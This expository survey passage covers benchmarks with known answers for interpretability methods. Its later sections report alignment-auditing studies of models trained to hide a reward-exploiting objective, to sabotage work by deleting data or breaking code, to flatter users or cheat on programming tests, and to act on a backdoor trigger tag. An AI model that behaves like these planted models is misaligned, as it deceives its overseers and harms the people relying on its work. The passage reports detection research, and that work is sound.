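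Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows at least as fast as the cube of the distance from the minimum. They also cite a proof that the version of the algorithm that uses all the data at each step diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. A chain that starts at a minimum and takes small steps may never get far enough away to diverge. But nobody has proved that it samples the neighbourhood of the minimum correctly, so tests against known answers are the best available evidence that it does.

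### Known answers from deep linear networks

Calculating λ exactly usually requires a technique called resolution of singularities. It changes the coordinates until the loss near the minimum is a product of powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, which has a λ of 1/4. The calculation is intractable for most networks.

A deep linear network is an exception. It multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no ReLU or similar function in between, so it can only compute what a single matrix could. But many choices of matrices have the same product, so the loss has a complicated set of minima.

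In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest λ among all the optimal parameter settings of such a network. If there are N layers, each a d × d matrix, and the true function is a matrix of rank r, the formula reduces to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N),

plus a correction of at most N/16. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 has 10 million parameters. If the true rank is 250, its lowest λ is about 373,000, far below the 5 million it would have if the data determined every parameter.

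Other optimal settings of the same network can have a higher λ. Suppose a network has two layers, each a 2 × 2 matrix, and the true function always returns zero. If both matrices are zero, λ is 1.5. If the second matrix is the identity and the first is zero, the output stays near zero only if all four entries of the first matrix do, so λ is 2. Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) analysed the geometry of the optimal settings in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*. Hitchcock and Hoogland used those results to calculate λ at any optimal setting from the ranks of the products of neighbouring layers.

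This fixed a weakness in an earlier test, in which Lau and colleagues generated parameters at random and compared their estimates with Aoyagi's minimum. That minimum is only a lower bound on the true value at a given parameter setting. In the two-layer example, an estimate of 1.5 at a setting whose true λ is 2 would have matched the minimum exactly but been 25% too low.

### The benchmark

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers at two kinds of optimum. "Special" optima have the lowest λ and are the most degenerate. They tested these in networks with about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. "Generic" optima are chosen more arbitrarily. Calculating their λ requires solving a series of optimisation problems, which limited these tests to networks with about 10,000 parameters.

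To create a test case, they built layers with a known λ and then applied random changes of basis, which made the weights look less artificial without changing λ. Each run used a million simulated examples and 50,000 steps, and averaged the loss over the last tenth of the steps. They ran only one chain per network so that they could test more networks, so they could not compare chains with R-hat.

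Relative error was the true λ minus the estimate, divided by the true λ. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD on the 10-million-parameter networks, a significant fraction of runs failed numerically at those step sizes. Two variants that adjust the step for each parameter, based on the RMSProp and Adam training methods, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had the best combination of average error and scatter. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters and narrower at 100 million than at 10 million.

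Hitchcock and Hoogland also took pairs of networks and checked whether the one with the higher true λ got the higher estimate. The RMSProp and Adam variants again did best over a wide range of step sizes, and they ranked networks well even at some step sizes too small for accurate estimates. This result is encouraging for researchers who care mainly about changes in λ. But the test was fairly easy, because networks in the same size class varied greatly in width and rank. Under the formula, true values in the 10-million class can differ by a factor of more than 20, whereas λ may change much less during one network's training.

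RMSProp's failures were also easier to detect. When the step size was too large, its estimates jumped far above d/2, the theoretical maximum. The Adam variant deteriorated gradually, and its recorded losses did not clearly show the problem.

### Errors that depend on the kind of optimum

On the smaller networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could test both kinds of optimum, the direction of the error depended on the sampler and the optimum:

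| Sampler | Difference from plain SGLD | Special optima | Generic optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | None | Too low | Accurate |
| RMSProp SGLD | Separate step size for each parameter | Accurate or slightly high | Too high |
| Adam SGLD | Separate step sizes and averaged gradients | Accurate or slightly high | Too high |
| SGHMC | Momentum | Fairly accurate | Accurate, with less scatter |
| SGNHT | Momentum with self-adjusting friction | Fairly accurate | Accurate, with less scatter |

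The two samplers with momentum seemed best overall in this test, although RMSProp and Adam beat them at special optima in the largest networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why RMSProp and Adam gave values that were too high at generic optima, or test whether this also happens in large networks.

These errors could mislead someone tracking a network through training. Suppose the network moves from a generic optimum to a more degenerate one, so its true λ falls. Plain SGLD's estimate would go from accurate to too low, and RMSProp's from too high to roughly accurate. Both would exaggerate the fall, so their agreement would not be good evidence that they had measured it correctly. No single correction factor would fix this, because the error depends on the kind of optimum, which nobody knows for a real transformer.

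### When accuracy cannot be scored

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried plain SGLD and the RMSProp variant on a small language model with four layers of attention heads. The model's true coefficients are unknown, so they compared how stable the estimates were. For one attention head, the RMSProp estimates followed similar curves over training at different step sizes, while the plain SGLD estimates did not. RMSProp's recorded losses also had fewer spikes.

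This stability is a good reason to prefer RMSProp, because an estimate that changes with an arbitrary step size cannot be right at every setting. But it is only weak evidence that RMSProp's estimates are accurate. At the generic optima of linear networks, they had relatively little scatter but were systematically too high.

### From linear networks to transformers

Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the number of independent constraints that define the nearby set of optimal parameters. A loss of w⁴ has one constraint, w = 0, but its λ is 1/4, not 1/2. A sampler could therefore do perfectly on the benchmark and still fail on a loss like w⁴. Exact values from two other sources could help fill this gap. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial loss with two parameters,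 and *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers ReLU networks with three layers.

A known answer can also be wrong if its assumptions fail. Ferry and colleagues studied low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a network by adding the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. A standard formula gives λ for such a product if every relevant change in it affects the network's output. In one test with simulated data, the estimates fell below the formula's value, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. When the adaptation had the same rank as the true change, the estimates agreed with a prediction from the actual curvature of the loss. The frozen network had prevented some changes from affecting the output, so anyone using the standard formula as ground truth would have wrongly blamed the estimator. The coefficient of one component therefore depends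 on the network around it.

Real networks may not be at a minimum of the loss that researchers use for sampling. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that, with a badly chosen step size, a chain could drop into a different solution with a lower loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more serious problem in the language model Pythia-1B. They ran 48 chains of plain SGLD at standard settings on a task of predicting closing brackets. By the end, a typical weight had moved by about three times its usual size, and all the chains had left the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged.

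Most of the estimates were negative, with a median of −172 at one setting, although λ cannot be negative. The sampling had in effect trained the model on the bracket task, so the average loss fell below the starting loss. Keeping the chains in the region required a γ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss had almost no influence on the samples. Success on a linear network with 100 million parameters therefore does not guarantee success on a transformer. However, these chains took only 160 steps and did not use RMSProp, so other SGLD estimates on large models may still be accurate.

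The choice of settings remains a weak point. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for the same trained network changed steadily with the logarithm of γ, and advises keeping the settings constant when comparing estimates. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes choosing settings mainly by looking at plots of the loss during sampling. But a flat plot does not prove convergence, because it can conceal extremely slow changes, as *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns.

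The benchmark therefore provides more support for comparing checkpoints of one network at fixed settings than for trusting any single value for a transformer. Even a comparison needs independent evidence about what changed in the network. Ji and colleagues looked for such evidence by restricting the samples to the region where predictions barely changed. When they changed the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the median gap between the average loss and the value predicted from its curvature alone was 0.04%, so at that scale the Fisher matrix already contained nearly all the information. At the end of training, the components' estimated coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing each component. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Even a perfect estimate may not match those effects, because λ measures how tightly the data constrain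 a component, which can differ from how much the component contributes to the output.

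## Interpretability methods tested on planted features

The local learning coefficient measures how complex a network or component is, but not what it computes. Other interpretability methods try to identify the concepts a network represents, or the steps it takes to reach an answer. Researchers can test these methods by planting known concepts or steps in a network.

Such tests began with input attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by its importance to the network's output. In 2019, Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes. A network trained to recognise the scenes relied little on these objects, so a good attribution method should give their pixels low scores. A year earlier, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had replaced trained networks' weights with random ones and found that some attribution maps barely changed,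 so those maps revealed little about what the networks had learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that later debates about explaining language models by their attention patterns echoed the earlier ones about input attribution.

### What a sparse autoencoder measures

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one concept. A common hypothesis is that each concept, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation x is a sum of the few features present:

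x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ.

Here fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features. The activation for a word in a French contract might be 3 times the "French" direction plus 2 times the "legal text" direction. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once, which researchers call superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions and strengths. It turns an activation into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

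z = f(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

The function f sets most of the entries to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of W₂ is the latent's direction. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises using many latents. Researchers then treat each latent's direction as an estimate of a true fⱼ. They label the latent by looking at the text that activates it, and they sometimes change its value to alter the model's behaviour.

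This objective measures only goodness of fit and sparsity, and does not include the true features. There is no list of them for a trained language model either, because training adjusts the weights to predict the next word, and nobody chooses or records what each direction represents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, explains that researchers therefore rely on indirect scores to compare autoencoders. Planted features are known in advance, so researchers can compare them directly with the features an autoencoder finds.

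### 3,200 planted directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. They made each artificial activation by adding together about 20 of these features with random strengths. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8, which means an angle of less than 37 degrees.

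In the simplest version, every feature was active equally often. The TopK design, which keeps only the 20 largest latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, which keeps an average of 20 latents per activation across a batch, found 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet these three designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonably good.

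Wrong directions can fit this well because there are 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. If each further choice fitted the remainder equally well, 20 choices would account for more than 90% of the squared length, even if none of the directions were real features.

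TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to determine the features. The other designs must therefore have failed because of how they select or learn latents. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

In real language models, some features are active far more often than others. In a test that imitated this, the planted features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 activation in 16 to 1 in 300,000. The TopK design recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

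The autoencoders found mainly the most common features, and finding the rest would improve their training objective only slightly. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features supply about 59% of all feature activity, while the rarest half supplies less than 1%. An autoencoder could miss that entire half and barely increase its reconstruction error. This seriously limits autoencoders' use for finding things a model does only rarely.

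### Partly random autoencoders on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues next trained autoencoders on activations from two real language models, whose true features nobody knows. As a kind of negative control, they also trained versions with one part fixed at or kept close to random values. If the standard scores measured whether an autoencoder had found real features, these versions should have scored much worse.

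A "frozen decoder" had random latent directions that training could not change. A "frozen encoder" had random weights for deciding which latents to activate, though training could still adjust the thresholds and the latent directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, the latent directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

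| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak. The soft-frozen version also nearly matched the trained one on interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. For that score, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict which passages will activate it.

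These results are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they may seem, because no single random version matched the trained one on every score. Across all the models, layers and designs in the main comparison, the trained autoencoders did significantly better than the random ones in 21 of 30 tests on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen latents could also have learned a lot about real features, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have one of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with a real feature to about 0.3. With that limit, the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score only to 0.68.

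The experiment therefore supports Korznikov and colleagues' narrower conclusion that good scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found real features. It does not show that trained autoencoders find no real features.

### Correlated and hierarchical features

The planted features in that study were independent, but real concepts are related; a text about golden retrievers, for example, is also about dogs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at once. It also adds weaker correlations between features and makes some features much more common than others. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

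When one feature implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", an autoencoder can score better on its training objective by learning the wrong latents. Suppose the two features' directions are perpendicular and both are active with strength 1. Two correct latents have a total sparsity penalty of 2λ. One latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds the activation just as well with a strength of √2, so its penalty is 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore learn a "golden retriever" latent that includes the dog direction, and a "dog" latent that stays off for golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption.

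Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their autoencoders fewer latents (4,096) than there were true features, because the same is probably true of autoencoders for real language models. They measured how well each latent detected its closest true feature using the F1 score, which combines completeness (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects) with reliability (the share of its detections that are correct). The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. It trains the first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own, and does the same with progressively larger groups. Simple classifiers trained with the true answers averaged 0.974, so the activations contained more information about the features than any autoencoder extracted.

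Matching-pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstruction of any design in the test but recovered the true features poorly. These autoencoders choose one latent, subtract its contribution, choose the best latent for what remains, and repeat. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, making them overlap more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features even less well, while the other designs explained less of the variance. When features overlap heavily, some wrong direction will usually fit the remainder, and a step-by-step search is good at finding it.

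The ranking of the designs depends on the details of the test. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK again recovered the features best, and Matryoshka did worst. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery. Korznikov and colleagues took the closest latent for each true feature, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched latents and features one to one. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a recovery percentage depends on the matching rule. Later work can also change the width of the autoencoder. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new training method on SynthSAEBench with as many latents as there are true features.

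TopK's success on SynthSAEBench also complicates another of Korznikov and colleagues' conclusions. On real activations, partly random versions of TopK scored almost as well as the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues took this as a sign that TopK had succeeded earlier only because the artificial data was simple. But if the standard scores cannot distinguish real features from random directions, they may also fail to show a real advantage for TopK.

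### Scoring the benchmarks with a perfect autoencoder

Chanin used planted features to test the standard scores for autoencoders. He trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and built a perfect one with 4,096 of the true directions and their exact strengths. A valid score should be highest for the perfect autoencoder and rank the others roughly by how well they recovered the features.

One score, called spurious correlation removal, failed this test. The tester trains a classifier on examples in which two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. The tester then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting of ten latents, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because it needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so switching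 off ten also removes useful information. With 500 latents switched off, the score had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the autoencoders' directions matched the true ones, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

Another score, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for similar classes. At the standard setting, the rank correlation between this score and how closely the autoencoders matched the true directions was −0.03. The correlation rose to 0.42 when Chanin calculated the score on rarer features that the autoencoders were too narrow to represent.

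Probing did better, with correlations of up to 0.87. But with 16 latents, the probing score could not distinguish good autoencoders from better ones. Almost every trained autoencoder identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also shuffled the latent directions of an autoencoder trained on a real language model, giving each latent another's direction. Automated interpretability and two versions of probing gave almost exactly the same scores as before. These scores use only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, so they cannot detect wrong directions. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoder with a frozen decoder did so well on probing, because its encoder was fully trained. The editing score did detect the shuffling, falling from 0.70 to 0.29.

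Scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation also fell to nearly zero after the shuffle, although neither metric ranked working autoencoders properly. Detecting severe damage is evidently much easier than ranking autoencoders that all work fairly well. The trained autoencoder scored 0.86 on probing, but one with random weights and the same average number of active latents still scored 0.74, so a score of 0.74 is no evidence of learned features.

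Chanin recommends abandoning both scores that failed. Some of the evidence against them comes from a real language model, where both scores fell at some settings as autoencoders trained for longer. However, the results for spurious correlation removal varied between versions of the artificial data, with correlations from −0.10 to 0.90 at the standard setting. Chanin could not check editing or automated interpretability against planted features, because both require concepts that can be described in words.

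### Whether planted features assume the theory

All these tests plant features that are directions, add together and are active a few at a time, as the theory behind sparse autoencoders assumes. If a language model represents some concepts in another way, such as along a curve, an autoencoder could recover every planted feature and still describe the language model wrongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody knows which settings would be realistic. Success on planted features is therefore a best-case result, like calibration on data simulated from the fitted model.

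Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore give more weight to failure on planted tests than to success. Current autoencoder designs struggle on these tests even though the theory holds in them. This weakens the common defence that autoencoders do poorly on language models because the theory may not hold exactly there.

This argument works only if the artificial data are no harder than real data in the ways that matter. In SynthSAEBench, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in the sanity-check study, the average is about 0.36, so that study's features are probably far more crowded than real ones. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only make the task harder,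 but less crowding would make it easier. The better defence of their equal-frequency test is that TopK solved it almost perfectly. SynthSAEBench seems to be stronger evidence that autoencoders would also fail on real models.

### Networks with built-in circuits

Researchers can know which features a network represents without knowing how it uses them. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. To test methods for finding circuits, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know.

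*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These weights look unlike those of trained networks, so *InterpBench* (2024) trained 86 small transformers to have more realistic weights while keeping known circuits. ACDC, which removes connections and checks whether the output changes, found the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing did and about as well as EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

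As with SynthSAEBench, a method's failure on these small networks is more informative than its success, because each network performs only one simple task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that also covers ordinary language models, points out that people can build circuits by hand only for fairly simple tasks.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, added eight networks to InterpBench and trained a network to recognise circuits from examples. Its median AUROC on 16 cases left out of its training was 0.946, meaning a randomly chosen true connection scored higher than a randomly chosen false one about 95% of the time. A second new method, fitted to each case separately, reached 0.950. Both were competitive with the older methods.

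A method with a high AUROC can still select mostly false connections, because most connections are usually outside the circuit. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, 20 of them in the circuit. A method with an AUROC of 0.95 might find 18 of the 20 but also select 98 false ones. Its completeness would be 90%, but its reliability only 16%. Kepler's vetting software had the same problem with weak signals, where false detections greatly outnumbered real ones.

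After a circuit has been correctly identified, its components still need to be explained. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents 84 of the InterpBench circuits and asked them to work out what each of 163 components did. The agents could run experiments on the networks. The best agent chose the right role from five categories 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The best score for identifying the overall task was 83%. Written explanations of individual components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses from what they observed, but often failed to test them properly.

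### When the score favours the worse circuit

In an ordinary language model, researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They keep the circuit's connections, replace the signals on all the others, and check how closely the output matches that of the full model. The replacement signals can be taken from another prompt, averaged over many prompts, or set to zero.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. They made many alternatives of equal size by swapping parts of known circuits for other parts. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7–16.3% of pairs on ten InterpBench tasks, and in 4.4–7.8% on four tasks in ordinary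 language models.

Replacing activations with zeros was much riskier. On one InterpBench task, faithfulness scores computed with this method ranked the wrong circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit matched the full model's answers less often than the other circuit, by an average of 61 percentage points.

Replacing the surrounding signals makes a circuit work under conditions that may never occur in the full model, and a worse circuit may happen to perform better under them. Geng and colleagues supported this explanation by restoring some of the original signals, which reversed 96 of 100 errors they had selected. However, their measure of which circuit is better also replaces signals, and it counts matching answers rather than overlap with the planted circuit. Faithfulness compares whole probability distributions,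 while their measure uses only the final answer. This difference may explain some of the small disagreements, but the 61-point losses are too large to be convincingly explained this way.

Overlap with a known circuit is harder to interpret in ordinary language models because several different circuits may be equally valid, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by controlling where a language model could learn a new behaviour, in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They added small trainable parts throughout the model and trained it to give a fixed hostile reply whenever a prompt began with a particular tag. Examples of this behaviour could change only a designated subset of the added parts, while ordinary examples could change all of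 them. To check that the behaviour depended on the designated parts, the researchers switched them off and tested whether it disappeared on new prompts.

The circuits their search method found lay mostly within the designated parts, far more often than chance would predict. This test is more realistic than one on a tiny compiled network because the surrounding model had learned from ordinary text. But the researchers didn't know which of the designated parts the true circuit used, so they could measure how much of a recovered circuit lay within those parts, but not how much of the true circuit the method had found.

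## Behaviours and concepts planted in language models

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a language model without controlling which parts of the network produce it. In an auditing game, other people or AI agents then try to find the behaviour without knowing what it is. Like LIGO's secret injection of 2010, the game tests the whole investigation, including the investigators' judgement.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that companies use to train language models, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that the three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. With only one team limited to prompts, we can't tell whether access or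 skill made the difference.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can start afresh any number of times. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's activations and searching its training data were essential. But the researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

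### 56 models with known behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test cases by planting 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, which had shown the behaviour in tests, and then tell the trained model that it was PRISM-4. A further round of training, in a weaker and a stronger version, made the models less likely to state the behaviour when asked. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two versions of the further training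 give 56 models.

The researchers also tested each model for its planted behaviour in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. Every model showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. But the researchers did not remove the original model's own quirks, so an investigator could report a real problem that nobody had planted and get no credit for it.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten predictions, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The success rate therefore measures completeness and not reliability, because nine wrong predictions cost the agent nothing. These are some of the results, averaged over all 56 models with 16 investigations of each:

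| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

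Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. In the versions with generated prompts, another language model wrote many varied inputs for the tool, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of models trained on documents and then given the weaker further training, but in 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger further training. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded about 85% of the time on the document-trained models. Its overall rate of 58% implies a rate of about 31% on the others. Continuing raw text is similar to what the document-trained models were trained to do, so much of this tool's advantage may come from how the researchers planted the behaviours.

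Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders added little overall, but they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 investigations with them and 1 of 16 without.

Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not improve the agent's results. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool it had. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the investigations where that was available. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that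 worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. As with HERA's analysis of radio data, testing each step separately would have missed these failures.

### An audit with control models

AuditBench does not measure how often an investigator would accuse a normal model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included negative controls in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. The controls were two other versions with no sabotage training.

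An automated agent tested all five models in thousands of conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to study the results, and correctly classified all five as saboteurs or controls. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. The researcher put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two controls.

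The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the agent averaged over thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The choice of controls also affected the result. Both control models behaved worse overall than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs' averages look less unusual. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have identified all three saboteurs without human help if the comparison had been with the released model.

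### Traces of narrow training

The main objection to these tests is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, and there is good evidence for this. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words).

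These differences revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had learned to favour cats from training on only number sequences. When the researchers translated its activation difference into words, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding a magnified version of the difference to a model's activations usually made the model write text similar to its training data.

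They then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. After asking each model five questions, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. For specific details, the rates were 30% with the information and 1% without it.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the trace, predictions became worse on the training data but better on ordinary text for two of the three models they tested. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A method that relies on these traces could therefore do well on planted behaviours but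 fail on one that emerged from broad training.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly reduces the problem. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer did well in any setting. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. Researchers who dilute the training data to make a test more realistic therefore need to check again that the model has the property they meant to plant.

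Later designs partly address this objection. Half the conversations in AuditBench's demonstration training were ordinary, and the agent found the resulting models harder to investigate than the document-trained models. The overfitting explanation would predict this, although the two methods differed in many other ways. Treutlein and colleagues took their training prompts from real work at Anthropic and included normal responses to unrelated tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models still come from narrow fine-tuning, and that nobody knows which training method best imitates the behaviours future models might acquire. The spread between 22% and 51% is therefore more informative than any overall average, and even the lower figure could be too high for natural behaviours.

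### A concept added to a running model

Researchers can also plant a concept in a model temporarily, without training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published in 2025, that test whether a model can report a change to its own activations.

To get a direction for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activation for other words. The result is a vector v. While the model was answering a different question, he replaced the activation h in one layer with

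h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey counted a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept, and if the report came before the model had used the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best in the test, and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

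Success depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection, peaking about two thirds of the way through the model at strengths of 2 to 4. The model usually reported nothing when the injection was weaker, while the concept dominated the answer when it was stronger. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model described a speck of dust as if it were really there. When the injection was in later layers, the model sometimes used the word without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after using the word.

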